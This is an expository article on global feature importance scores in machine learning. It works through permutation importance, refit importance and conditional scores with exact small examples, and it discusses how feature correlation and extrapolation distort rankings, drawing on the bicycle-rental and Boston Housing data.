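# Global feature importance scores and the hidden assumptions that can invalidate them

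## What a global importance score is

A global importance score is a single number that summarises the role of one input variable in a machine-learning model's predictions over a whole dataset, whereas a local explanation covers a single prediction. These scores are commonly used because nobody can tell by inspecting most modern models which inputs matter. Analysts usually publish them as a ranked list or as a bar chart with the longest bar on top.

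*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data scientist who wants to know which features matter most for predicting bicycle rentals. A feature is an input variable of a model, such as the temperature, season, humidity, wind speed or day of the week. Her dataset, which is often used for teaching, covers 731 days of a rental scheme, with 12 features for each day. She trains a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict the target, which is the number of rentals on each day. On days held back from training, the forest accounts for about 90% of the variation in rentals. She then computes two popular importance scores. Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error when she shuffles one feature's values across the days. Refit importance, also called LOCO for "leave one covariate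 out", is the rise in error when she retrains the model without the feature. The two scores rank the features differently, and she doesn't know which ranking to believe.

Both lists can be correct, because her question is ambiguous. "Which feature matters most?" could mean which one this forest relies on most, which one is the best single predictor of the day's rentals, which one the operator could stop recording without harm, or which one would change the number of rentals if somebody could change it. These questions have different answers when features overlap, and in the rental data they overlap a lot. For example, temperature varies with the season. Statisticians measure this with correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is close to either end when two quantities nearly follow a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Once a model has the season, temperature adds less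 than it would on its own, and any score has to credit the shared information to one of the two, to both or to neither.

Scientists who use these scores are often aware of the ambiguity. *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026), a study of magnetic fields for fusion devices, notes that importance has no unique definition and therefore computes two global scores, one that ignores dependence between features and one that takes some of it into account. Both identified torsion, a measure of how a curve twists out of its plane, as a key feature. This agreement is stronger evidence than either score alone, because the two scores fail in different circumstances. The bicycle data show what happens when such scores disagree.

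### The model or the data behind it

The data scientist's scores describe her random forest, but she wants to learn about bicycle rentals. Ewald and colleagues distinguish the model from the data-generating process, the real-world mechanism that produced the records. They think analysts often care about the process and use the model as a stand-in because they can't access the process directly. The model is a more trustworthy stand-in when it makes small errors on new data, though even an accurate model can use different features than the process does.

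Suppose a lender's model decides credit applications using income and ignores savings. A refused applicant who wants to understand the decision should be told that savings played no part. The same answer would mislead an economist who wants to know what is associated with repayment, because savings may carry a lot of information about repayment that the model doesn't use.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two aims in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They studied the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a prediction among the features. Applying the rule requires specifying what the model would predict if some of the features were missing. Filling in the missing values without regard to the remaining features stays true to the model, while filling them in with values that normally accompany the remaining features stays true to the data. Earlier papers had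 argued that one option or the other was generally right. Chen and colleagues tried both on credit-risk modelling and on biological discovery, found that a different option did better in each, and concluded that the choice should depend on the application.

Each choice has a drawback. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that a method that is true to the model queries it on any combination of inputs, so it routinely evaluates implausible combinations that never occur in practice. The *ExplainerPFN* method is at the other extreme. It estimates attributions from the data and a list of predictions, with no access to the model, so it cannot be true to the model.

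### A statistic of a function

One description covers all of these scores. An ordinary statistic takes a large object, such as a dataset, and returns a small one, such as a mean or a median. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, observe that a trained model is a large object too. It is a function $f$ that assigns a prediction to every possible combination of inputs. A statistic of a function takes $f$, together with a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a particular data point $x$ where the calculation needs them, and returns a short list of numbers:

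$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k.$$

Global importance scores are computed from a model and a dataset, rather than at a single point $x$, and give one number per feature. They are statistics of a function, as are a model's average error on new data and the usual measures of fairness. Importance scores have no special status among these as "explanations". On this account, an explanation is first of all a summary, and anyone who claims that the summary is faithful or useful has to establish that separately.

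The account separates the mathematical form of a score from its interpretation. A score can be well defined and still not measure anything people wanted to know. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Nobody can strictly prove that a statistic does this, because the intuitive concept is informal, but some arguments come close. One is convergence, where people formalise the concept in several ways and the results turn out to be equivalent. This happened with computability in the 1930s, when Turing machines and two different-looking definitions turned out to describe the same functions. Another is derivation, where one lists the properties that any acceptable formalisation must have and shows that only one formula has them all.

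The many feature attribution methods for determining which features were important to a prediction give very different results, so they can't all formalise the same concept. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods lack an interpretation. Their argument mostly concerns scores for single predictions, but the two bicycle rankings diverge in the same way for a whole dataset.

The conclusion seems too strong for global scores. If the scores diverge, they can't all measure the same idea of importance, so the word "importance" on the axis of a chart lacks a clear meaning. But each score may still clearly measure its own idea. Bordt and colleagues grant that simple statistics that map a whole function to a single number often have an interpretation. For instance, a model with a low average error on new data will probably label the next case correctly. Refit importance is nearly as easy to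 interpret, since it measures how much worse the predictions get if one stops collecting the feature and trains the model again.

A statistic can be misused even when its meaning is clear, as the p-value shows. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses, the one-sided p-value is about 0.01, which is the probability of getting at least nine heads if the coin is fair. People regularly misread it as the probability that the coin is fair, but that also depends on how common crooked coins are, which isn't part of the calculation. The p-value is relatively simple, has a valid interpretation, and is taught in introductory courses, yet scientists and decision-makers still get it wrong. Bordt and colleagues find it unsurprising that the more complicated statistics of machine learning are misread too, especially since the papers that introduce them seldom discuss interpretation. They expect such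 statistics to be useful mainly to experts. One misreading they list is the belief that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant to the prediction.

Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, arrives at a similar programme from the side of estimation. She proposes to define the importance of feature $X_j$ as the expected difference in some summary $s_f$ of the model's output when one replaces the feature by a perturbed version $\tilde{X}_j$:

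$$I_f(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(s_f(X_j), s_f(\tilde{X}_j)\big)\big].$$

Here $d$ is any measure of difference that suits the problem. Because the target is defined exactly, one can check whether an estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, and estimate its margin of error by resampling the data. This is an improvement over a bar chart alone. But a narrow margin of error doesn't help the reader much if the score measures the wrong quantity, and Ghidini lists the purpose of an explanation among the problems that statistics alone won't settle.

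### Alone and in company

Importance can mean several things, and the most useful first distinction is between marginal and conditional association. A feature has a marginal association with the target if it carries information about the target on its own, and a conditional association if it adds information once the other features are known. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing importance scores, treats this as a central distinction among the methods.

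In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor with a panel of biomarkers may want to know which ones are associated with a disease, which is a question about marginal association. She may also want to know whether she has to measure a given biomarker to get the best possible prediction, which depends on its conditional association with the disease given the rest of the panel. An intermediate question is whether a few specific biomarkers could replace this one. A biomarker can have either the marginal or the conditional association without the other, as two small examples show.

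The first uses the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both". Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1, and let the target $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Given only $X_1$, $Y$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because $X_2$ is equally likely to match $X_1$ or differ from it. The best prediction is still one half, and the expected squared error is still 0.25, as with no information. The same is true given only $X_2$. Given both, the error falls to zero. Each feature therefore has no marginal association with the target but the strongest possible association conditional on the other feature.

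The noisy copy is the opposite case. Let $Y$ equal $X_1$, a Gaussian variable with variance 1, and let $X_2$ be $X_1$ plus independent noise with variance 0.1. The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_2$ alone removes about 91% of the squared error. But $X_2$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is known, because $X_1$ determines $Y$ exactly. So $X_2$ has a strong marginal association with $Y$ but no conditional association given $X_1$.

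No single score can therefore test for both kinds of association, as Ewald and colleagues point out. Conditional association is also harder to estimate from data. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, simulated a version of the noisy copy example with three informative features, a close copy of each and twelve features of pure noise. Plain correlation with the target gave the copies high scores at every sample size. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial twin and aims to detect conditional association, pushed the copies' scores towards zero and separated them from the originals better as the sample grew from 50 to 5,000.

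The scores in this family that are based on prediction error measure how much the error changes under a particular manipulation, such as shuffling or refitting. Their meaning depends partly on which manipulation is used, and *xplainfi* warns against treating them as general measures of statistical dependence.

### Five ways to be irrelevant

Raskutti and colleagues approach the whole subject from the zero end of the scale. In classical statistics a null hypothesis spells out what it would mean for an effect to be absent. They do the same for importance and ask what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. They find five main answers in use. (Their name for the predictive sense is "risk-based", risk being the expected loss, and a loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is.)

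| Sense | The feature is irrelevant if | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the prediction never changes when only this feature changes | the model alone |
| Marginal | the target is statistically independent of the feature | the data |
| Conditional | the target is independent of the feature, given all the others | the data |
| Predictive | the best model without the feature has the same expected loss as the best model with it | the data, the class of models and the loss |
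| Causal | setting the feature to another value from outside leaves the distribution of the target as it was | the process behind the data |

XOR and the noisy copy show that the marginal and conditional senses differ. Correlation between features can't explain the whole difference, because the two coins in XOR are independent. If a feature is independent of the others and conditionally irrelevant, it is also marginally irrelevant. Inferring conditional irrelevance from marginal irrelevance requires both independence and something like an absence of interactions, which are cases where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

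Functional and conditional importance can differ when features duplicate each other. Suppose $X_2$ is a perfect copy of $X_1$, and both the target and the model are the average of the two, $f = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$. Each feature is conditionally irrelevant because the other already determines the target, but both are functionally relevant because changing either one changes the model's output. For example, changing the input from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1. However, (2, 0) never occurs, since the two features are always equal. Another model, $f = x_2$, ignores $X_1$ and makes identical predictions on every input that can occur. The data therefore can't show which formula is right, so the functional score for $X_1$ depends on how the training procedure selects between them.

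The predictive and conditional senses coincide when the class of models is rich enough and the loss is suitable, but either condition can fail. Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, let $X_2 = X_1^2$, and let the target equal $X_2$. Anyone who has $X_1$ can square it, so $X_2$ adds no information. But an analyst who allows only linear models still needs $X_2$, because without it her best model is a constant and her loss rises from zero to about 0.09. The two senses can also differ because of the loss. Under squared error the best prediction is the average outcome, so a feature that affects only the spread around that average gets a predictive importance of exactly zero, even though the target depends on it.

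The causal sense requires assumptions about the world that the other four do not. A feature can cause the target without improving a prediction that already uses the remaining features.

Importance methods also disagree on real data. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve of them to a random forest that sorts breast tumours into two types, using 300 molecular measurements on 461 samples. The protein beta-catenin scored high on integrated gradients, a method that follows the slope of the model's output, but knockoffs detected no dependence between the protein and the tumour type given the other measurements. One microRNA scored high on knockoffs and on the lasso, a linear regression that tends to drop redundant features, yet the forest's average prediction hardly changed with its value. A laboratory that chose the top-scoring features for follow-up experiments would therefore choose different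 ones depending on the method. This case can't show which method is right, because nobody knows the true answer for these tumours, and some of the disagreement may be estimation error. The measurements also overlap heavily, and a typical one has a correlation of 0.72 with the measurement closest to it.

Raskutti and colleagues see disagreement between methods as potentially informative because it can indicate that the methods measure different things. This reading is more hopeful than that of Bordt and colleagues, but compatible with it. A score has a definite meaning once its user specifies which kind of irrelevance a zero represents. Published rankings seldom include this information.

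### Three features and a first score

A definition of zero still leaves open how large a score should be when it isn't zero, and rankings depend on size. A small artificial case makes this concrete, with numbers that one can work out exactly. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $X_3$ is independent of both. The target is

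$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is the best one possible, $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and the loss is the squared error. All three features are relevant in the functional, marginal, conditional and predictive senses, and they enter the model with the same weight. A reader might well expect a three-way tie.

The simplest score compares the best prediction from one feature alone with the best constant prediction. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines this marginal importance as

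$$\psi_j = \mathcal{R}^*_{\varnothing} - \mathcal{R}^*_{\{j\}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}^*_{\varnothing}$ is the lowest expected loss without any features and $\mathcal{R}^*_{\{j\}}$ the lowest expected loss with feature $j$ only. Ewald and colleagues call the same quantity "leave one covariate in".

Without features, the best prediction is the mean of $Y$, which is 0, and the expected loss is the variance of $Y$. The three features and the noise contribute 1 each, and the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ contributes another $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$, for a total of 5.8. Given $X_1$, the mean of $X_2$ is $0.9X_1$, so the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $X_1 + 0.9X_1 = 1.9X_1$. The loss falls by the variance of that prediction, $1.9^2 = 3.61$, to 2.19. By symmetry, $X_2$ alone also reduces the loss by 3.61. With $X_3$ alone, the best prediction is $X_3$, which reduces the loss by 1,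 to 4.8.

| Feature | Weight in the model | Loss saved by the feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 3.61 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 3.61 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1.00 |

So $X_1$ scores more than three and a half times as high as $X_3$, although the model treats them identically. The difference arises because $X_1$ is a good substitute for $X_2$ when $X_2$ is absent. Even a feature with no role of its own can get a high score this way. If $X_1$ were deleted from the formula for $Y$ and nothing else changed, it would still score 0.81 because of its correlation with $X_2$, not far below the score of $X_3$.

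The scores also don't add up to the full model's reduction in loss. They total 8.22, but the full model reduces the loss by only 4.8, from 5.8 to the noise variance of 1. The total is too large because it counts the information shared by $X_1$ and $X_2$ twice. None of this is a defect when the scores are used to choose a single feature to keep. $X_1$ and $X_2$ tie for first, and $X_3$ is far behind. Other importance scores, computed for the same model on the same data, rank these three features differently.

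## Shuffling one feature and the assumption that features are unrelated

Permutation importance is the rise in loss from shuffling one feature. In the small example, it gives all three features the same score, as their equal weights suggest.

In the bicycle data, the analyst first records the forest's average error on the days she held back from training. She then takes the column of temperatures and deals its values out again at random. A day in January may now have the temperature of a day in August, while it keeps its own season, humidity and number of rentals. She runs the same forest on the altered table, without retraining it, and subtracts the old error from the new one. Because a single shuffle can be lucky or unlucky, she usually repeats this and averages. For a dataset of $N$ rows, the score of feature $j$ is

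$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y_i$ is the target in row $i$, $x_i$ is the row's features, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is the same row with a shuffled value of feature $j$.

Leo Breiman introduced the score in 2001, in the paper that introduced random forests. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the rows, and Breiman measured each tree's error on the rows left out of its sample. The formula doesn't require trees, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici extended it to any model. They averaged over all possible shuffles instead of relying on one, and derived bounds on the estimation error. They also studied how the score varies over all models that predict about equally well. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues against the method, but acknowledges that it takes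 little computation, has no settings to tune, works for any model and is simple to explain to people in applied fields.

### The score of a linear model

For a linear model fitted by least squares, one can work out the score exactly. Replacing the value $x_j$ by a shuffled value $\tilde{x}_j$ changes the prediction by $\hat\beta_j(\tilde{x}_j - x_j)$, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. The new squared error is the old one, plus the square of this change, plus a cross term that multiplies the change by the model's original error. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so the cross term averages out to zero. What remains is the average squared change. Two independent draws from the same distribution differ, in average squared terms, by twice its variance, which gives

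$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\,\hat\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

In the small example, all three coefficients and all three variances are 1, so shuffling any one feature raises the loss from 1 to 3, which gives that feature a score of 2.

| Feature | Weight in the model | Loss saved by the feature alone | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 3.61 | 2 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 3.61 | 2 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |

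The correlation of 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$ does not appear in the formula. If the analyst replaced $X_3$ by its mean of 0 in every row, the loss would rise by only 1, the variance that $X_3$ contributes to the target. The formula has a factor of 2 because shuffling makes the model base its predictions on wrong values of $X_3$, which raises the loss by twice as much. The score is therefore larger than the value of the information in the feature, even in this ideal case.

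### Rows that could never occur

Shuffling a feature breaks its link with the target, as intended, but also breaks its links with the other features. This is harmless if the features are independent, since any combination of their values could have occurred in the original data. If they are dependent, the shuffled table contains rows unlike any in the training data, and the model has to extrapolate to make predictions for them. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a dataset that records sex and pregnancy. After the pregnancy column is shuffled, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

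Shuffling one feature can even produce rows that are mathematically impossible. Gamma-ray astronomers describe each flash of light in their telescopes by several features, including a density computed from the flash's size, width and length. If they shuffle only the width, the density in the altered row no longer matches the row's size, width and length. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) calls the resulting extrapolation effect non-negligible.

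In the small example, the values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ by more than 1.34 (three standard deviations of their difference) in about 0.3% of the rows. After a shuffle of $X_1$, they differ by that much in about 34% of the rows. The model $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ is also correct for these odd combinations, so the score doesn't suffer. But the training data hardly constrain what a flexible model does there. Suppose the training procedure had returned

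$$g = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

instead. On real rows, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are close together and the extra term is small, so the loss is 1.03 instead of 1. On shuffled rows the extra term is often large. The permutation importance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ rises from 2 to 4.97 each, while $X_3$ stays at 2. An analyst could barely tell the two models apart by their accuracy on new data, yet one produces a three-way tie and the other puts the correlated pair far ahead.

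Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found an extreme case in the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records of house values with 13 features. Their linear regression with an interaction term for every pair of features was the most accurate of the three models they examined and explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. Permutation importance ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220. The variance of the house values is only about 84, so guessing the average value every time would have been much more accurate than using the model on the shuffled table. When they restricted the shuffling to roughly preserve the relation between zoning and the other features, the score fell to about 0.72.

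Part of such a drop can come from how restricted shuffling defines importance, because it gives correlated features lower scores even when the model is exactly right. But Borgonovo and colleagues also compared the predictions themselves. Free shuffling produced a heavy tail of extreme predictions that restricted shuffling largely removed, which is direct evidence that extrapolation inflated the score.

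### Ten features with known coefficients

Nobody knows the right ranking for house values, so Hooker and Mentch built a simulation in which the right ranking is known. The 2021 journal version of their paper, written with Siyu Zhou, has become the usual reference for the problem. In the simulation, the target is a weighted sum of ten features plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 and so has a variance of 1/12, which can be put into the linear-model formula to get the score that an exact model would produce.

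| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation importance of an exact model |
|---|---|---|
| $X_6$ | 0 | 0 |
| $X_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| $X_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| $X_1$ to $X_5$ | 1 | 0.167 |
| $X_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| $X_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 |

Hooker and Mentch made all the features independent except $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose correlation parameter they set to 0 or 0.9. They trained a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear regression on 2,000 rows, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. When the parameter was 0, all three models reproduced the order in the table, including the five-way tie. When it was 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, which have the same coefficient, and frequently above $X_9$, which has a larger one. The linear regression kept the correct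 order.

More data helped only partly. A variant of the experiment lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8, so that both should rank below $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and varied the correlation and the number of rows. In small samples, even moderate correlation pushed the pair above the three stronger features. As the sample grew, this error disappeared at low correlations but only shrank at high ones. There, even with 5,000 rows, the pair's average rank never fell below 5 (higher means more important), when it should have been 4.

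The result for neural networks is less robust than the one for forests. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software, only the forest inflated the scores of the correlated pair. The network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. Its average squared error was about 0.01, which is as low as the noise allows, compared with about 0.12 for the forest. The network had therefore probably learned something close to the true formula, which also holds in regions without data.

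### Why forests overrate the correlated pair

A decision tree splits the input space into boxes and predicts, for every point in a box, the average target of the training rows inside it. Hooker and Mentch explain the effect with a simpler case. The target is $X_1$ plus a little noise, and $X_2$ is irrelevant but has a 0.9 correlation with $X_1$. On a plot of the two features, the training rows lie along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, and the other two corners are almost empty.

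If the shuffle changes $X_2$ from 0.9 to 0.1 in a row at (0.9, 0.9), the new point, (0.9, 0.1), is in the empty bottom-right corner. Every box must contain some training rows, so the box around this point must extend to the diagonal. In some trees it extends up to rows where both features are large, and the prediction is about 0.9. In others it extends left to rows where both are small, and the prediction is about 0.1. The forest averages its trees and predicts something in between, although the correct prediction is still 0.9. The loss goes up, so $X_2$ gets a positive score even though the target doesn't depend on it.

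This explains how an irrelevant feature can gain importance from a relevant one, but it doesn't fully explain why both scores rise in the ten-feature simulation, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equally relevant. Hooker and Mentch add that the two features rise and fall together, so their joint effect on the target is large. The trees therefore split on one or the other more often, and their predictions flatten out less near the edges of the range.

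Neural networks, which don't predict local averages, have a different pattern of errors. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the two-feature problem and found that the networks' predictions differed more from each other farther from the data. These differences increase the squared error, and the increase counts as importance.

A linear regression extends its slopes into the corners that contain no data. This is correct in the simulation because the true relationship is linear, but regression doesn't have this advantage in general. The regression for the Boston houses had interaction terms, and extrapolation distorted its scores much more than those of the random forest that Borgonovo and colleagues trained on the same data.

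Correlated features can also get scores that are too low. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), a study applying machine learning to topology, warns that shuffling one of two nearly identical features may do little damage because the model can get similar information from the other. This is true if the model already spreads its weight over both, but it can't switch to the other feature after the shuffle because it isn't retrained. Suppose the target equals $X_1$, which has a variance of 1, and $X_2$ is an exact copy. The model $f = x_1$ gives the two features scores of 2 and 0. The model $f = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ makes the same predictions on every real row but gives them 0.5 each. If ten identical copies shared the weight equally, each would score 0.02, and all of them could end up at the bottom of a ranking. Whether correlation raises or lowers a score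 therefore depends on which model training happened to produce.

### An exact copy

Ewald and colleagues constructed a case in which the score is positive although no feature has anything to do with the target. Let $Y$ and $X_1$ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let the model be

$$f = x_1 - x_2.$$

The model predicts 0 on every real row. This is the best possible prediction, because the features carry no information about $Y$, and the expected loss is the variance of $Y$, which is 1. After $X_1$ is shuffled, the two terms no longer cancel, so the prediction becomes the difference between two independent variables and has a variance of 2. The loss rises to 3, so the permutation importance of $X_1$ is 2, the same as for each relevant feature in the small example. By symmetry, the importance of $X_2$ is also 2.

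The linear-model formula gives the same answer, since the coefficients are 1 and −1 and both variances are 1. The formula is correct for the model, even though these coefficients give no information about $Y$.

Ordinary training can produce a model close to this one, as happened by accident in a simulation by Ewald and colleagues. They generated 10,000 rows with five features. The target depended on two of them and was unrelated to $X_1$ and $X_2$, which was a very close copy of $X_1$. They trained a linear model with interactions on 70% of the rows, and it explained more than 99% of the variation in the target in the remaining rows. The model also contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which had almost no effect on real rows. By the formula, these two coefficients alone give $X_1$ and $X_2$ a permutation importance of about 0.26 each, about 25 times the model's test error of 0.0103.

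### The dispute over what the score measures

Researchers agree on these examples but disagree about which kind of association permutation importance detects. According to Ewald and colleagues, a non-zero score means that a feature has a marginal association with the target, provided the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same target value. Independence among the features overall isn't enough. In the XOR example, the two coins are independent and neither has a marginal association with the target, but shuffling one of them raises a perfect model's squared error from 0 to 0.5.

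Interpreting a score of zero requires even more assumptions. Ewald and colleagues show that it implies no marginal association with the target if the feature is independent of the others, both overall and for any given target value, and if the model is the best possible one under cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities that is especially large for confident mistakes. They conclude that the score is unsuitable for questions about conditional association. In the bicycle data, the top features in the permutation ranking may therefore rank high because they share information with other features, and might have no association with rentals.

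Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, take the opposite view. They think any importance score should be zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to the other features, and they prove that permutation importance satisfies this if the model is the ideal predictor $m$, which returns the average target for each combination of features. Their proof for squared error assumes that the target is $m(X)$ plus independent noise. The noise then cancels out of the score, which leaves

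$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m(X_j, X_{-j}) - m(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j})\big)^2\Big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features and $\tilde{X}_j$ for the shuffled values. An average of squares is zero only if the prediction practically never changes, which means that $m$ doesn't use the feature. Under the same assumption, the ideal predictor leaves out a feature exactly when the feature is conditionally irrelevant. On this account, training has already filtered out the redundant features before anybody shuffles anything.

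Their counterexamples to the marginal reading resemble two cases from the previous section. One is a feature like the noisy copy, which scores zero because the ideal model uses only the original, and the other is a version of XOR, where the score is positive. They also show that the conditions under which Ewald and colleagues interpret a zero are strong enough to imply conditional irrelevance too. If a feature is independent of the target, and independent of the other features given the target, then it is jointly independent of the target and the other features, so it cannot improve the prediction.

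These theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Ewald and colleagues allow any fitted model, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider the ideal one and assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes the exact copy. The conditional reading of a zero seems better founded, provided that the model is close to ideal, but that is a substantial condition. The near copy satisfies the assumption about exact functions, yet the model still contained the spurious term after training on 7,000 rows. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives no guarantee for a finite sample, and they know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance. Earlier work they cite found that an ordinary t-test fails to control false positives, particularly when the correlation is high.

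Their experiments suggest that the filtering often works. They simulated 5,000 rows of ten features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring features, and trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small trees. Permutation importance was about zero for an irrelevant feature, but a score that considered the feature alone was not. They found the same pattern for the year in the bicycle data. The year is probably redundant there, since the version that Ewald and colleagues describe also includes the number of days since the start of 2011. However, features with a correlation of 0.6 are far from near copies of each other, so the main simulation doesn't test the case that worries Ewald and colleagues most.

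The dispute is mostly about scores of zero, but a ranking depends on the sizes of all the scores. In the small example, $X_1$ is largely redundant once $X_2$ is known and $X_3$ isn't redundant at all, yet all three features score 2. So even with an ideal model, the size of a feature's score doesn't measure how much the feature adds.

### A test for extrapolation

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether extrapolation has corrupted a trained forest's importance scores, so an analyst can check without switching to a more computationally intensive method. The test relies on the fact that a tree's prediction for a row depends only on the training rows in the same box. If those training rows are far from the row being predicted, the tree is extrapolating.

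Before training the forest, the analyst adds a column of random numbers generated independently of the rest of the data. After training, she shuffles a feature and computes, for each row, the average distance to the training rows that determine its prediction. She does the same after shuffling the random column. If the feature is independent of the others, the two distances should be about equal on average. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, she randomly swaps the two distances within each row, many times over, and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as extreme as the observed one. A low p-value means that shuffling the feature moves rows further from the forest's training data than shuffling the random column does.

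Foote and Krizanc first simulated a target that was the sum of eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. Typical p-values for the pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the medians for the six independent features were well above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. These have a correlation of zero, so a table of correlations would not have shown that they were related. When they arranged six features in two correlated blocks of three and left two independent, the forest's permutation importance ranked the independent two last. If the features had equal variances, an exact model of a plain sum would have given all eight the same importance. A block with a correlation of only 0.25 had middling p-values and slightly inflated scores.

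Another example used a dataset of 178 Italian wines, where the task was to identify the grape variety from 13 measurements. The test gave low p-values for proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol. Permutation importance exceeded conditional permutation importance most for these four features.

Foote and Krizanc use conditional permutation importance as the ground truth, which is questionable. In their first simulation, an exact model would have no extrapolation error, yet it would still give each correlated feature a permutation importance of 2 and a conditional importance of about 0.88. A gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong. The test doesn't depend on this comparison because it measures distances directly. But a model can be accurate far from the data, so a low p-value is a reason to distrust a score but doesn't prove it wrong.

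The test's distance measure relies on the boxes of a tree, so it doesn't carry over to a neural network as it stands. The test also fails when there are many features, because all distances become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows, the p-values for dependent features rose as the number of features went from 10 to 250, and other distance measures didn't fix this. For a prostate cancer dataset, Foote and Krizanc first compressed 630 genes into seven combinations. The p-values were lowest for three combinations that were more strongly correlated with the rest, but the evidence was weak because the test set had only 34 patients.

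### When shuffling answers the right question

Permutation importance correctly measures how much worse the fitted model's predictions would get if one input took unrelated values and nothing else changed. Sometimes people want to know this. Suppose the rental company's weather feed breaks and delivers temperatures from random days. The forest will then have to make predictions for January days with August temperatures, and the company needs to know how it behaves on these impossible rows. A lender who worries that applicants might falsify one field of a form has the same need. Even the score of 2 in the exact-copy example is accurate in this sense, because a faulty measurement of $X_1$ would ruin predictions that had been as good as possible.

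Permutation importance also has a more principled defence. Reyero Lobo and colleagues discuss Verdinelli and Wasserman's proposal that a feature's importance shouldn't depend on its correlation with other features and should equal its squared coefficient in a linear model. Permutation importance meets the second requirement, up to a factor of 2, if all features have a variance of 1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether correlation should matter depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry some of the same information. Someone who wants to know what each adds to the other would give both less importance, while someone who only wants useful predictors might not.

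To describe only the model, however, it is better to measure importance without the loss. Let the model be $f = x_1$, and let the target be independent of $X_1$, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared loss is 2 before and after the shuffle, so the permutation importance is zero, although every prediction depends on $X_1$. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a measure that detects this dependence. It is half the average squared change in the model's output after a shuffle, and it is zero only if the model doesn't use the feature. For a model that predicts perfectly, permutation importance is twice this measure.

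The data scientist with the bicycle data wants to learn about rentals, so August temperatures in January are a problem for her. She can restrict the shuffling so that temperatures stay plausible for their season, or retrain the forest without temperature. However, restricted shuffling can substantially underestimate the importance of features that are highly correlated with others, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

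## Respecting correlation by conditional shuffling or refitting

Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher death rates, so the complication rate looks like a good predictor of mortality. But the association disappears among equally ill patients, because it arises only from hospitals with more serious cases having more complications and more deaths. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) uses this example to argue that most applications call for a conditional score, which here measures what the complication rate adds once the severity of illness is known. An analyst can compute such a score by shuffling the feature only among similar cases, or by retraining the model without it.

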